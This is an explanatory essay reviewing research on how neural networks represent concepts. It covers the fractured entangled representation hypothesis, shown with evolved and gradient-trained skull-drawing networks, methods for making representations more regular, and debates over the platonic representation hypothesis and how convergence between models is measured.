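A model could match every human judgement and still organise its knowledge very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network stores one concept several times in disconnected pieces, such as separate procedures for counting bricks and counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which stores each concept once and keeps independent concepts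 separate.

Their evidence comes from tiny networks that each generate one picture. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and outputs the colour at that point.

1. On a website called Picbreeder, users repeatedly chose pictures they liked, and the site produced variations of the networks behind them. Without aiming for it, users eventually arrived at a nearly symmetrical skull.
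2. Kumar and colleagues gave a network of the same design random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two pictures looked identical.
3. They drew a picture of each internal unit's activation at every point. In the evolved network, symmetry appeared in the early layers, and some units corresponded to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained network, the units formed an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only at the output.
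4. They varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, single weights could change the size of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained one, they only distorted the picture.

The difference remained when the researchers changed the weights in random directions, so it was not just a result of examining individual units or weights. It also appeared in two other Picbreeder images. These results are convincing evidence that very different representations can produce the same output.

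This comparison is weaker evidence about gradient descent in general. The evolved network's ancestors produced symmetrical images long before any resembled a skull, and people tend to choose regular patterns. The trained network had a fixed target from the start. Woolley and Stanley had earlier found that evolution towards fixed target images also produced more bloated networks, so the fixed objective may matter more than the training algorithm.

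### From pictures of skulls to large models

A network trained to draw a single skull gains little from a general rule about symmetry. It sees every point of the picture, so it can learn the two halves separately without making errors. A large model sees many examples of the same regularity and has to handle new ones, so it benefits from reusing what it has learned. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a fractured representation, and they suggest training on many skulls as a future experiment.

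Their examples from large models may point to fractured representations. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. An image generator in GPT-4o could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. These tests involved very few trials, and a model can fail for reasons other than fracture, such as a strong learned bias toward typical images of apes. Success doesn't rule out fracture either, because the trained skull shows that a network can produce a perfect output from a fractured representation, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell whether its representation is fractured.

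For an is-a hierarchy, fracture would mean that a model has separate versions of "animal" for different tasks or kinds of animal. Some internal evidence suggests fracture. Sakata and colleagues needed different linear maps for different domains, and their edits sometimes changed a city's region without changing its country. But Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same features for smallness in English, French and Chinese, as expected of a unified representation. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes typical networks as falling short of a small set of reusable principles, but says that some networks find simple structures that apply across a whole domain.

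In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried to produce more regular representations directly. They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct a network's internal activations and rewarded the network for making them easy to reconstruct. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had more symmetrical internal patterns than networks trained in the ordinary way.

They also trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo 97. An ordinary transformer, trained with a standard penalty on large weights, fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. With the autoencoder, the median transformer solved new examples in about one-twelfth as many steps, not counting the training of the autoencoder.

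This experiment supports the idea that regular representations help a network generalise. It also limits the pessimistic reading of the skull, because the ordinary transformer eventually developed highly regular patterns too. Sheppard and colleagues have not yet shown that their method helps large language models or improves the representation of categories.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

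Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms. As vision and language models grow, the distances between items in a vision model become more like those in a language model. If people and networks learn from the same world, their representations might converge too.

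The main evidence is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each item i, researchers find its k nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, and calculate the share that the two lists have in common:

$$m_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

A high overlap is weak evidence that two models agree at broad levels. Suppose both place dogs next to wolves, oaks next to elms, and cars next to trucks. Their overlap at k = 1 is perfect, but one model could place the animals near the trees, as a category of living things would require, while the other places them near the vehicles.

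Other measures compare the whole arrangement, but their scores can rise with model size for reasons unrelated to convergence. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the larger pair has more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) by comparing the scores with those from randomly reordered data. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that after this correction, the upward trends in several global measures largely disappeared, while the trend in neighbour overlap remained. Models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours but not on the distances between them.

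Researchers still disagree about whether models converge. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that correcting the best score across layers can itself remove the global trend, so they consider global convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation.

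Representations can converge locally and still be fractured. The two skull networks produce identical outputs but differ inside, and two language models could likewise have similar embeddings at one layer while computing them in different ways. The uncertain part of the platonic hypothesis matters most for levels of abstraction, because broad categories depend on how distant groups are arranged. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision models with different training objectives arranged these groups differently, and that the arrangements became much more alike after the models were retrained on human-like judgements. In those models at least, ordinary training had not produced a shared hierarchy.
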